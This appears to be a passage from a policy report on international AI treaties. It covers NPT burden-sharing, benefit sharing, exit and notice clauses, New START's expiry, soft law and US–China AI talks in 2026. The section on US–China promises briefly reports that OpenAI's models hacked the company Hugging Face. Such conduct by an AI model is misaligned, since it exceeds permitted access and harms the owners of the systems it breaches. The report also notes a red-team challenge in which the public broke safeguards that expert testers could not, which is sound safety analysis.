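Four days later, Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, told the treaty's review conference that his country had eliminated thousands of weapons since the 1990s and was mainly replacing ageing systems (United States, 2026). He blamed Russia and China for the lack of progress and wanted both in any future agreement. According to the Arms Control Association, China's disarmament chief, Sun Xiaobo, had already accused "one certain country" of trying to shift the responsibility that came with having the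 largest arsenal.

The American and Chinese positions depend partly on what counts as an equal burden. Suppose the United States has 5,000 warheads and China has 600, roughly their present stockpiles. If each halved its stockpile, they would keep 2,500 and 300. If each gave up 300, they would keep 4,700 and 300. A common ceiling of 600 would require the United States to give up 4,400 and China to give up none. Each rule treats the two countries equally in some respect, so an appeal to equality cannot determine which rule to choose.

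At the conference, the five nuclear-weapon states still worked together to weaken the draft final document. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was cut or weakened between the first and last drafts, including the urgency of disarmament, criticism of growing arsenals, no first use, a successor to New START and the principle that extending the treaty does not mean keeping weapons forever. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that the five also forced out language calling on them to begin disarmament negotiations. The final draft asked only for "constructive dialogue" that might help later talks.

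Other members successfully defended a passage supporting the nuclear test ban, but the whole document failed when the United States and Iran could not agree on the sentence about Iran. The United States then proposed adopting the paragraphs on improving the review process as a separate decision, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too. The proposals that failed included a plan for the nuclear-weapon states to discuss their national reports with the other members at the next conference, in 2031.

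Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to expect others to keep their side of the bargain regardless. Most have kept it so far. North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal, and Chatham House notes that far fewer states have nuclear weapons than analysts feared in the 1960s. Non-nuclear members gain a great deal from one another's restraint, whatever the five nuclear-weapon states do. For example, Japan and South Korea are each safer if the other has no bomb.

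A bargain can thus last even though many members consider it unfair, as long as they would be worse off without it. But unfairness makes them less willing to accept new burdens. Brazil has refused the IAEA's stricter inspections partly because the nuclear-weapon states have not disarmed. *A Broken Bargain*, published by BASIC, a British think tank that works on nuclear policy, argues that the treaty has kept its legal force but lost political legitimacy, because only one side now faces demands for restraint.

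Behind a veil of ignorance, states might accept five nuclear powers for a while if the only alternative was thirty. They would have much less reason to let the five keep their weapons permanently, unless they thought disarmament would make the weakest states less safe. Some supporters of deterrence think so, but the nuclear-weapon states did not offer the treaty on those terms in 1968.

### Common but differentiated responsibilities

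Climate treaties also give countries different duties, but the heavier duties mostly fall on the rich and powerful. Under the 1992 UN climate convention, countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". All should act, but developed countries should take the lead, since they produced most past emissions and can better afford to cut. But the countries with the largest past emissions are not always the ones that can best afford to cut. Singapore is rich but emitted little in the past, while Ukraine has large past emissions and a modest income.

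The Kyoto Protocol used a fixed list to decide which countries had emissions limits, and this soon became a problem. China had no limit, although it overtook the United States as the largest emitter around 2006. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against joining any treaty that set limits for developed countries without also setting them for developing ones. The Paris Agreement kept the principle of differentiated responsibilities but added the phrase "in the light of different national circumstances". An AI treaty could avoid Kyoto's problem by tying each country's duties to a measure that changes over time, such as its computing power or income.

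Harvard International Review reports a worry that limits on AI could stop poorer countries from catching up. Exempting them would be much riskier than it was under the Kyoto Protocol, because a single unmonitored data centre might produce a dangerous AI system. It would be safer to keep the same limit for everyone and make rich countries pay more of the cost. They could fund inspections and compensate poorer members, much as the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund did.

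### What leading states could share

Several proposals would reward states for restraint with a share of AI's benefits. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe modelled "Chips for Peace" on Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As Hatz describes it, members would regulate their own frontier developers, share AI's benefits widely and withhold essential inputs from non-members. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes similar institutions based on control of computing power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews another plan, in which an international body would certify states that met its standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

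Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, divide what states could share into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money. To show why access may not spread evenly by itself, they point out that a standard ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere in early 2025. That came to $240 a year, at least a fifth of average annual income in the poorest countries.

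Atoms for Peace also shows the risk of sharing technology. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. How safely a state can share AI depends on what the recipient could do with it and whether the state could take it back.

| What a leading state could share | Can it take this back? | Main danger |
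|---|---|---|
| Money | Not once it has paid | The recipient may spend it on chips |
| New medicines and other finished products | Mostly not | Low for most products |
| Monitored access to a model | Yes, at any time | Misuse that the monitors miss |
| Computing power for running models | Yes, if it stays in the giver's data centres | The recipient may use it for AI research |
| Advanced chips | No, except by cutting off spare parts and software | Breakout |
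| Model weights | No | Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards |

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, suggests offering specialised models for fields such as healthcare, or general models one to three generations old. It also suggests offering defensive technology, such as protection against biological weapons. These options are fairly safe, and some could also benefit rich countries, because a disease that a poor country stops early is less likely to reach them.

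However, when the giver keeps control of a technology to make sharing it safer, the technology is less valuable to the recipient. A country that runs its hospitals on a foreign model has to worry that the owner will switch it off during a dispute. Dennis and colleagues point out that a broken promise could leave a country more dependent than if nobody had offered help, and that leading states could use access to extract concessions. Money, medicines and training for local engineers avoid most of this problem, so they seem the best things to offer first.

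According to the essay, sharing benefits alone probably wouldn't persuade China to stop developing very advanced AI. The essay distinguishes this from power sharing, which changes the balance of power between giver and recipient and could mean giving China a say in how the United States uses its most capable models. That would be a much larger concession than selling cheap subscriptions, but also closer to what China would be giving up.

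### Whether a promise to share later is credible

Suppose the leader in a race to develop AI has a 70 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100 and its rival has a 30 percent chance. Racing costs each of them 10, so the expected gain from racing is 60 for the leader and 20 for the rival. If the rival stays out, the leader can win without racing. If it then paid the rival 25 and kept 75, both would be better off than if they had raced.

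But the rival has to give up the race before it receives the payment, so it would accept only if it thought the leader was at least 80 percent likely to pay. Sharing technology in advance would not necessarily help. If it raised the rival's chance of winning to 45 percent, racing would be worth 35 to the rival, and the promised 25 would no longer be enough. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology intensifies a race in this way.

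States can make their promises more believable by keeping smaller ones first, placing money with a third party, or proceeding in stages that each side can reverse. For instance, China might halt a project without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke its word. But *Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that a state with extremely advanced AI might be able to break almost any commitment with little harm to itself, which would make its promise least reliable when the payment came due.

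OpenAI's history gives some reason to doubt promises of future benefits. The company first capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. In 2025, when it needed more investment, it dropped the cap and gave the nonprofit a stake in the company instead. That stake may prove very valuable, but OpenAI still changed the terms once they became inconvenient. Governments have done the same with disarmament under Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States that give up the chance to develop advanced AI should therefore ask for as much of their compensation as possible in advance.

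### Whether limits would freeze the ranking

The NPT's 1967 cut-off fixed which countries it recognises as nuclear-weapon states, and a treaty on AI could create a similarly closed group. Hatz notes that proposals for a club of advanced states risk dividing the world into haves and have-nots, as critics say the nuclear treaties did. Countries can resent being given a lower rank. The Washington Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain, the United States and Japan battleships in the ratio 5:5:3, and many Japanese officers saw their country's smaller share as a humiliation. Their resentment contributed to Japan's decision to leave the treaty.

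A limit on AI can preserve the leading country's advantage or let its rivals catch up, depending on how it is designed. Suppose the leading country's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability and its rival's scores 60. A ban on training new models would keep the gap at 40, while a common ceiling of 100 would stop the leader from advancing but let the rival catch up. A ceiling of 120 would let the leader improve for a while, but the rival could still catch up eventually.

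The MIRI draft is closer to a ban, so each country would stay at about the level it had reached. The draft could be fairer if the leading country gave other members monitored access to its existing models, although they would depend on the leader for that access. Countries that are behind should also compare the treaty with having no treaty. If the race would put the leader permanently ahead, a freeze at 100 and 60 might be the best outcome its rival could get.

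Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, who also studied the Baruch Plan, argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. As Hatz reports, they think a similar AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what would make AI stable. This suggests that a power with a comfortable lead will seldom offer equal terms, though it may become more willing as its lead shrinks.

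### Why the leaders might refuse

Leading states have serious reasons not to share AI. Their companies and investors paid for the technology and took the risk of failure, and Gauthier's theory does not require anyone to give up what they could have had without the others' cooperation. Rivals could also use shared technology in weapons, and terrorists could obtain it. Google DeepMind (2023) acknowledged this tension between spreading AI's benefits and keeping dangerous systems from proliferating.

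Many capable AI models are free to download and prices have fallen quickly, so a government may also think sharing is unnecessary. This is a fair point about ordinary uses of AI, but a much weaker reply to countries that agree not to build their own models, since they might reasonably expect payment for giving up an industry.

Domestic politics may also limit how much rich countries share. In 2023 only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's target of spending 0.7 percent of national income on foreign aid, according to Dennis and colleagues. Voters who will not support that much aid may not support large payments from AI profits, especially if some of them have lost their jobs to AI. American commitments were small even before the recent cuts to foreign aid. The US export bank authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American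 AI, and a later partnership pledged $100 million.

Finally, a leading state may think it can do better without a deal. In the first example of this section, the stronger state would refuse equal shares if it expected to get 60 on its own. Similarly, an American government that expected to win the AI race safely would see little reason to pay others to stay out of it. If it came to believe that the race might end in catastrophe for everyone, it would expect much less from racing and would do better by offering generous terms.

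## Duration, revision and withdrawal

Terms that suit every party at signing may not suit one of them later, if its lead shrinks, a new rival appears or the danger comes to seem smaller. States seldom accept the permanent obligation that Locke thought a person takes on by express consent, and most treaties include a procedure for withdrawal.

Termination ends a treaty for all its parties. Withdrawal ends it for one party and usually leaves the others bound, although a treaty between two states ends when either leaves. Amendment changes the terms of a treaty that stays in force. Negotiators can also write relaxation conditions into an agreement, which loosen its limits when met.

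### The price of an easy exit

In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. Suppose a government thinks it has a 70 percent chance of gaining 4 from a treaty and a 30 percent chance of losing 12. Without an exit clause, the expected value of joining is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 12 = −0.8, so the government stays out. If it could leave early and limit the loss to 2, the expected value would be 2.2.

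But its partner can leave too. If each has an independent 30 percent chance of leaving, and this government loses 2 if either leaves, the treaty has only a 49 percent chance of lasting and joining is worth about 0.9. If the loss were 4, perhaps because the government had to rebuild equipment it had scrapped, joining would be worth slightly less than nothing.

Helfer argues that exit clauses let governments make deeper commitments. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) presents a model in which it is best to start with less cooperation when governments can exit. Both can be true, because a wary government will promise more if it can leave than if it cannot, but less than if it were sure that everyone would stay.

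Most treaties let states leave. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found withdrawal clauses in 70 percent of a sample of agreements. In the same sample, 19 percent had escape clauses, which let a state suspend some obligations for a time without leaving. Only about 6 percent had no withdrawal clause, no escape clause and no limit on their duration. In earlier work, Koremenos found that governments more often set a fixed duration when they were unsure how an agreement's benefits would turn out.

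Negotiators also seem to tailor exit terms to the problem a treaty addresses. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) found longer notice periods where states were tempted to cheat or free ride. Treaties more often barred withdrawal for some years where governments wanted to bind themselves. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) studied 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with longer notice periods, although few agreements had them. So governments may value protection against a partner's sudden exit more than being able to leave quickly themselves.

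States use withdrawal clauses more often than many lawyers assumed. Helfer examined 5,416 multilateral treaties and counted 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, all from just 191 of the treaties. Many were friendly, since states often leave an old treaty when they join its replacement. Others were a bargaining tactic. The United States, for example, left the International Labour Organization in the 1970s to press for changes and later rejoined.

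Escape clauses, which let a state temporarily suspend its treaty obligations, suit trade better than AI. Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade used its emergency clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994 to protect industries from imports. A government can remove an emergency tariff when the crisis passes, but a state that suspended an AI treaty for three months could train a forbidden model in that time and still have it after returning to the treaty.

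### Why short agreements can discourage investment

Harstad shows that a short treaty can do harm by discouraging investment, an example of what economists call the hold-up problem. A country that has invested in renewable energy can cut emissions cheaply, so in the next negotiation the others press it to accept a tighter limit, while countries that have invested less can hold out for easier terms.

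Suppose clean technology costs a country 6 and saves it 10 over the technology's lifetime. If negotiators meet again soon and tighten the country's limit enough to take away half the saving, the country keeps only 5 and loses 1 by investing. If the limits last as long as the technology, it keeps all 10 and gains 4. When investment is very important, a series of short agreements can leave everyone worse off than no agreement. But long agreements have to set limits for several decades ahead, and nobody knows what those limits should be.

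Under a short AI treaty, a country that had converted its training clusters to other work would lose little under a strict limit, so its partners could demand a stricter one at renewal, while a country that had kept a large cluster ready could demand a looser one. This discourages conversion, which is a reason for a long treaty. But AI changes so fast that even a five-year limit may be badly wrong before it expires, so the case for frequent revision is stronger than it is for climate change.

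### When the text is silent

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets default rules for ending or leaving a treaty. Under Article 54, a treaty can end, or a party can leave it, either as its terms provide or at any time with the consent of all parties. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 allows a party to leave only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. The party must then give at least twelve months' notice.

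Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to leave a treaty. It can do so only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that Article 62 might apply if a state outside an AI treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. That seems doubtful, because negotiators would almost certainly foresee this danger. If they want it to be grounds for withdrawal, they should say so in the treaty.

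### How states have left

Finke surveyed the exit terms of the main arms control and environmental agreements. The table adds the 1987 treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF).

| Agreement | Duration | Notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | At least to the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone in 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, then indefinite | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 and 2003 |
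| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody has left |
| INF Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2019 |
| New START | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Expired in 2026 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Unlimited | 12 months, longer for a state at war | Nobody has left |
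| Paris Agreement | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 3 | The United States has left twice |
| Montreal Protocol | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 4 | Nobody has left |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its text says three.)

None of these treaties defines success or provides for lifting its limits once the danger has passed. Their exit clauses cover parties that want to leave early.

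Under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other members and the Security Council, but it does not need their approval. Other arms treaties use nearly the same words.

In March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, North Korea gave the required three months' notice that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal in June with one day left. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving almost at once, saying it had already served the rest of its notice. Helfer (2019) points out in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* that a state may revoke a notice before it takes effect. If the 1993 suspension was a revocation, North Korea had to give another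 three months' notice in 2003. Many governments do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States still accuses North Korea of violating the treaty.

The legal dispute made little practical difference. A new notice period would have ended in April 2003, more than three years before North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006. North Korea had learned to separate plutonium while it was a member, and it expelled the inspectors before announcing its withdrawal.

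Perkovich observes in *No Losers* that Russia has tended to cheat on arms agreements, while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. Russia was complying with the ABM Treaty when George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001. The treaty restricted the defences his administration wanted to build against missiles from countries such as Iran and North Korea. The day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an agreement to remove multiple warheads from land-based missiles.

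In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the INF Treaty, after Russia deployed a missile that the treaty banned, though Russia denied this. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. Perkovich suggests that Russia may also have come to see the treaty as unfavourable, and argues that a party that sees a treaty this way will be tempted to cheat or leave unless the others help restore the balance. The United States tested a previously banned type of missile sixteen days after the treaty ended, so it had evidently used the notice period to prepare.

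### The expiry of New START

New START expired without either country withdrawing. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia agreed to on 3 February 2021, two days before it would have expired, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, it promised to keep to the treaty's limits, but inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites a US government report that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

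In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the New START limits for another year. Donald Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that six days later Russia's foreign minister promised to respect the limits for as long as the United States did.

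American officials wanted a new treaty that would also cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to join disarmament talks "at this stage" and said the two larger powers should cut first. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned that Russia might be able to add warheads to its missiles faster than her country could if both abandoned the treaty's limits.

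The Shenzhen declaration in November promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that the five recognised nuclear powers have had such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. It recommends that they freeze the size of their forces while they negotiate. The day after the summit, the Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

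An expiry date favours whichever government prefers no agreement. An American president had to announce and defend the decision to end the ABM Treaty, but New START ended because one side did not answer an offer.

### How a limit on AI should end

Finke applies this history to a treaty that caps the computing power used to train AI models. The members are China and the NATO countries, some outsiders can still build fairly advanced AI, and members have no technical means of shutting down one another's projects. Finke judges possible relaxation conditions by four criteria:

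- accuracy, or how well the condition tracks whether the danger has really fallen, even when people try to manipulate it;
- preservation of sovereignty, or how much freedom it leaves a state that changes its mind;
- verifiability, or how clearly everyone can tell that someone has met it;
- precedent, or how well similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

The list follows Finke's ranking, from most to least important. The ranking assumes governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect large economic benefits from developing it safely. The table gives Finke's grades for accuracy and verifiability.

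| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the limit stays until all parties agree to lift it | Medium | High | The limit may outlast the danger |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers may spend the time preparing to race |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | Each state judges its own case |
| Progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope | High | Medium | Experts disagree about how much is enough |
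| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Someone could stage an incident to keep the limit |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | It would need unprecedented cooperation |
| Conditions that a new body works out later | Not graded | Not graded | The parties may never accept them |

A medium grade for the absence of incidents seems generous. Years of safe use would be good evidence about existing models, but the treaty exists because of more capable ones that nobody has built yet.

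Finke recommends a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing its limits. These conditions would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed states mainly to research and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke reverses this order by setting the limits first and the conditions for lifting them later.

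Postponing the hardest question makes a treaty easier to sign, but it gives each party a veto in the fifth year. NATO's 32 members and China would make 33 parties. If each had an independent 95 percent chance of accepting the proposed conditions, the chance that all would accept would be about 18 percent. The real odds would be better because allies tend to vote together. Finke suggests that the agreement of a smaller group could be enough, but that group would have to include the United States and China, the two parties most likely to disagree.

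### Stopping when the danger appears

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would by default allow development above a compute threshold to continue under strict oversight, including audits of models, security and how companies are run. An international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable.

The conditional treaty and Finke's would lead to much the same decisions if the institutes could always tell whether a system was safe, but they differ when the evidence is unclear. Under the conditional treaty, development continues until someone shows that it is too dangerous, while Finke's limit stays in place until the parties agree that it is safe to loosen it or the treaty expires. Governments give up much less at first under the conditional treaty, so more of them might sign. But the order to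 stop would come when a company is close to a valuable breakthrough, and its government may be tempted to ignore it.

The result also depends on who judges whether a system is dangerous. Safety institutes are mostly government bodies, and each may be lenient toward its own country's companies. Suppose the American and Chinese institutes each recognise 80 percent of dangerous systems and wrongly flag 10 percent of safe ones, and that their errors are independent. If both must agree before a pause, they stop 64 percent of dangerous systems and 1 percent of safe ones. If either can order a pause, they stop 96 percent of dangerous systems but also 19 percent of safe ones, and each government can delay its rival's companies.

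They would also need a standard for "unacceptable". The Observatory mentions the American nuclear regulator's goal of keeping the yearly chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000. Engineers can estimate that risk partly from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data on losing control of an AI system.

If companies must pass a test to continue, some will try to pass it without removing the danger. A test can mislead even when no one tries to cheat. In an experiment Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers, and none found a method that worked on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that accepted the first result as proof of safety would have relaxed its limits too early.

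People could also manipulate a test to keep a limit in place. A country that is ahead when development stops might prefer a permanent freeze, and so might a company whose existing models would face no new competition. According to Finke, Scher and colleagues suggest three conditions for ending the halt in the MIRI draft: a consensus that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a monitored global AI project. If all three were necessary and each had an independent 50 percent chance of being met within 20 years, the chance of meeting them all by then would be one in eight, so a halt meant to be temporary could easily last for generations.

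An expiry date prevents this, but it can also end a limit that is still needed. It might be better to keep the limit in force and require a public vote on it every few years. A majority that included both leading powers could relax the limit. Either power could still block this, but it would have to do so openly and give reasons. Finke's relaxation conditions only raise the limit, but the vote should also be able to lower it, much as the Montreal Protocol's members adjust theirs, because better algorithms weaken a fixed compute limit every year.

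### Whether four months is long enough

Finke bases the notice period on how quickly an outsider could catch up. Finke imagines a state outside the treaty that obtains enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction time for a very large, one-gigawatt site is 12 months, but one company has already built a smaller frontier data centre in about four. A member that gave notice on the day construction began would therefore be free to respond just as the outsider finished.

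Only about 24 (28%) of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied have notice periods of four months or less. Finke would include no withdrawal clause if no outsider could develop frontier AI.

The calculation assumes that members notice the construction immediately. If they took two months to find it, a member would still be bound for two months after the site was ready. Building times may also fall, and an outsider that already had a suitable data centre would not need to build one.

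A notice period also has to protect the remaining members from the one that leaves. At the rate calculated earlier for the MIRI draft, a state with 100,000 chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 23 days. If it obeyed the treaty until its notice ran out, the others would have a little under five months from the day it gave notice until it finished. That is plenty of time if their own chips are ready. If they have dismantled their clusters and need a year to rebuild them, the notice period would have to be more than 11 months. Members would then still be bound for about seven months after a fast outsider had finished building.

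No single notice period both guards against breakout by a member and lets members respond quickly to an outsider. A short one can work if all members keep their chips ready, but then every member is always a few weeks from breakout, and one notice of withdrawal could set off a race among all of them. Dismantling chips slows breakout, but it also slows the response to an outsider. Chip controls that reliably stopped outsiders from catching up would ease this conflict, because members could then safely accept a notice period of a year or more.

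A notice period also does not stop a state from cheating in secret, or from expelling inspectors and leaving at once, as North Korea did. Negotiators could reduce the reward for a sudden exit by making some duties outlast membership. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing foreign investments for 20 years after a state withdraws, and an AI treaty could similarly require a state that left to keep allowing inspections of chips it acquired as a member. But a government willing to break the notice rule might also refuse those inspections. Finke cites proposals for members to hold digital keys to one another's data centres, so that any of them could stop a training run. If the keys worked, a departing state could not use its chips for forbidden training before the notice period ended, even if it expelled inspectors.

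## Binding treaties, political declarations and company pledges

A state normally has to give notice before leaving a treaty, but a government can usually drop a purely political promise without notice and without breaking international law. Such promises are soft law, a term for declarations, codes and pledges that have no legal force. Most of what governments and companies have agreed about advanced AI is soft law.

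### Legal force, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (2000), by Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues, separates three properties of a commitment that can vary independently. Obligation is legal force, or whether breaking the commitment breaks the law. Precision is how exactly the wording fixes what each party must do. Delegation is how far the parties let an independent body interpret the rules, check conduct or settle disputes. A legally binding commitment can therefore be vague or lack independent oversight, although people often use "binding" to mean "strong".

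The Chemical Weapons Convention is legally binding and highly precise, and it has a permanent body that judges whether states are complying. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is also legally binding, but it is imprecise and no permanent body judges compliance with it. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among exporting countries that began in 1987, is not legally binding but is quite precise. Its guidelines call for the greatest restraint in exporting missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres.

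The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, is not based on a treaty either. But its assessors examine each country's laws, and banks grow wary of the countries on its published lists. A government may therefore risk more by ignoring a precise, well-monitored standard that is not legally binding than by breaking a vague treaty.

### Why states choose soft law

The political scientist Charles Lipson argued in 1991 that governments prefer informal agreements when they want speed, less publicity, no ratification or the freedom to change their minds. START I, a formal treaty, took about nine years to negotiate and more than three further years to take effect. Secrecy can matter even more than speed. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, John F. Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. He could hardly have kept that promise secret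 in a treaty, because the Senate would have had to vote on it and the UN Charter requires members to register their treaties.

When a leader makes a promise without going through the legislature, the next leader can abandon it, and the legislature has not funded inspectors or passed a law that companies must obey.

### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

The best case for commitments without a treaty comes from the last months of the Soviet Union. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, and would take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same, and Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar pledges eight days later. Boris Yeltsin renewed them for Russia in January 1992.

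Both countries withdrew thousands of warheads, and by May 1992 Russia had brought home the short-range weapons stationed in other former Soviet republics. Negotiators had never managed to limit these weapons by treaty, partly because they are small and hard to count.

The pledges were fairly precise but included no inspections. American officials later complained that Russia had not finished the promised cuts. Russia maintained that it had acted properly, and nobody could settle the matter. In 2023 Russia announced that it was moving short-range nuclear weapons into Belarus, one of the republics from which it had withdrawn them.

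Each government also had its own reasons to act. American artillery shells in Germany had little purpose once Soviet forces were leaving eastern Europe. After the failed coup of August 1991, both governments feared that unauthorized people might get hold of Soviet warheads. The withdrawals are good evidence that rivals can quickly give up weapons they no longer much want. Advanced AI is harder to give up because governments and companies expect it to become more valuable.

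### The Asilomar moratorium

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The group worried, for example, that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. They had no power to enforce the request, but no serious breach became known.

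About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with rules that matched laboratory precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976. The guidelines bound only researchers it funded, but these included most American biologists doing such work. In about two years, the voluntary pause gave way to conditions on funding, without a treaty or a new federal law.

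The moratorium had several advantages that an AI pause would lack. It covered a few kinds of experiment for about eight months. The scientists knew one another and had to publish to get credit, so a cheat would have had little to gain by hiding the work. Few companies had money at stake. (Genentech, the first big company to use the technique, dates from 1976.)

Asilomar also did not stop the Soviet Union from setting up a secret programme during the same years to make weapons using genetic engineering. It is a good precedent for restraint among people who share a profession and its rewards, but a poor one for restraint between rival governments.

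### What the United States and China have promised

American and Chinese officials have had to start their AI diplomacy twice, the first time at a meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. But the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) lists China's science and industry ministries among the participants, so the mismatch was probably only partial.

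That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to a White House statement reported in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The Geneva channel did not continue after the American government changed, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue, after two years without official talks.

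At their Washington summit in September 2026, the American and Chinese leaders set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists these as the seventh of eight results. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list uses "AI".

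Neither government has published a definition of an incident. The White House fact sheet does not give one (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer, and officials could reasonably disagree about whether such a case would qualify.

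The United States and the Soviet Union made specific commitments in their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war, and to give advance notice of any missile test that would go beyond its own territory toward the other. Without a duty like this, either side can ignore a communication channel. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

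The understanding from the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026 is weaker still. It appeared in no written statement, and the public knows of it mainly from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, but in the same interview he limited the rule to "major" actions and operations. The broad version might require a person to approve each shot fired by a ship's automatic missile defences, while the narrow one might not. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

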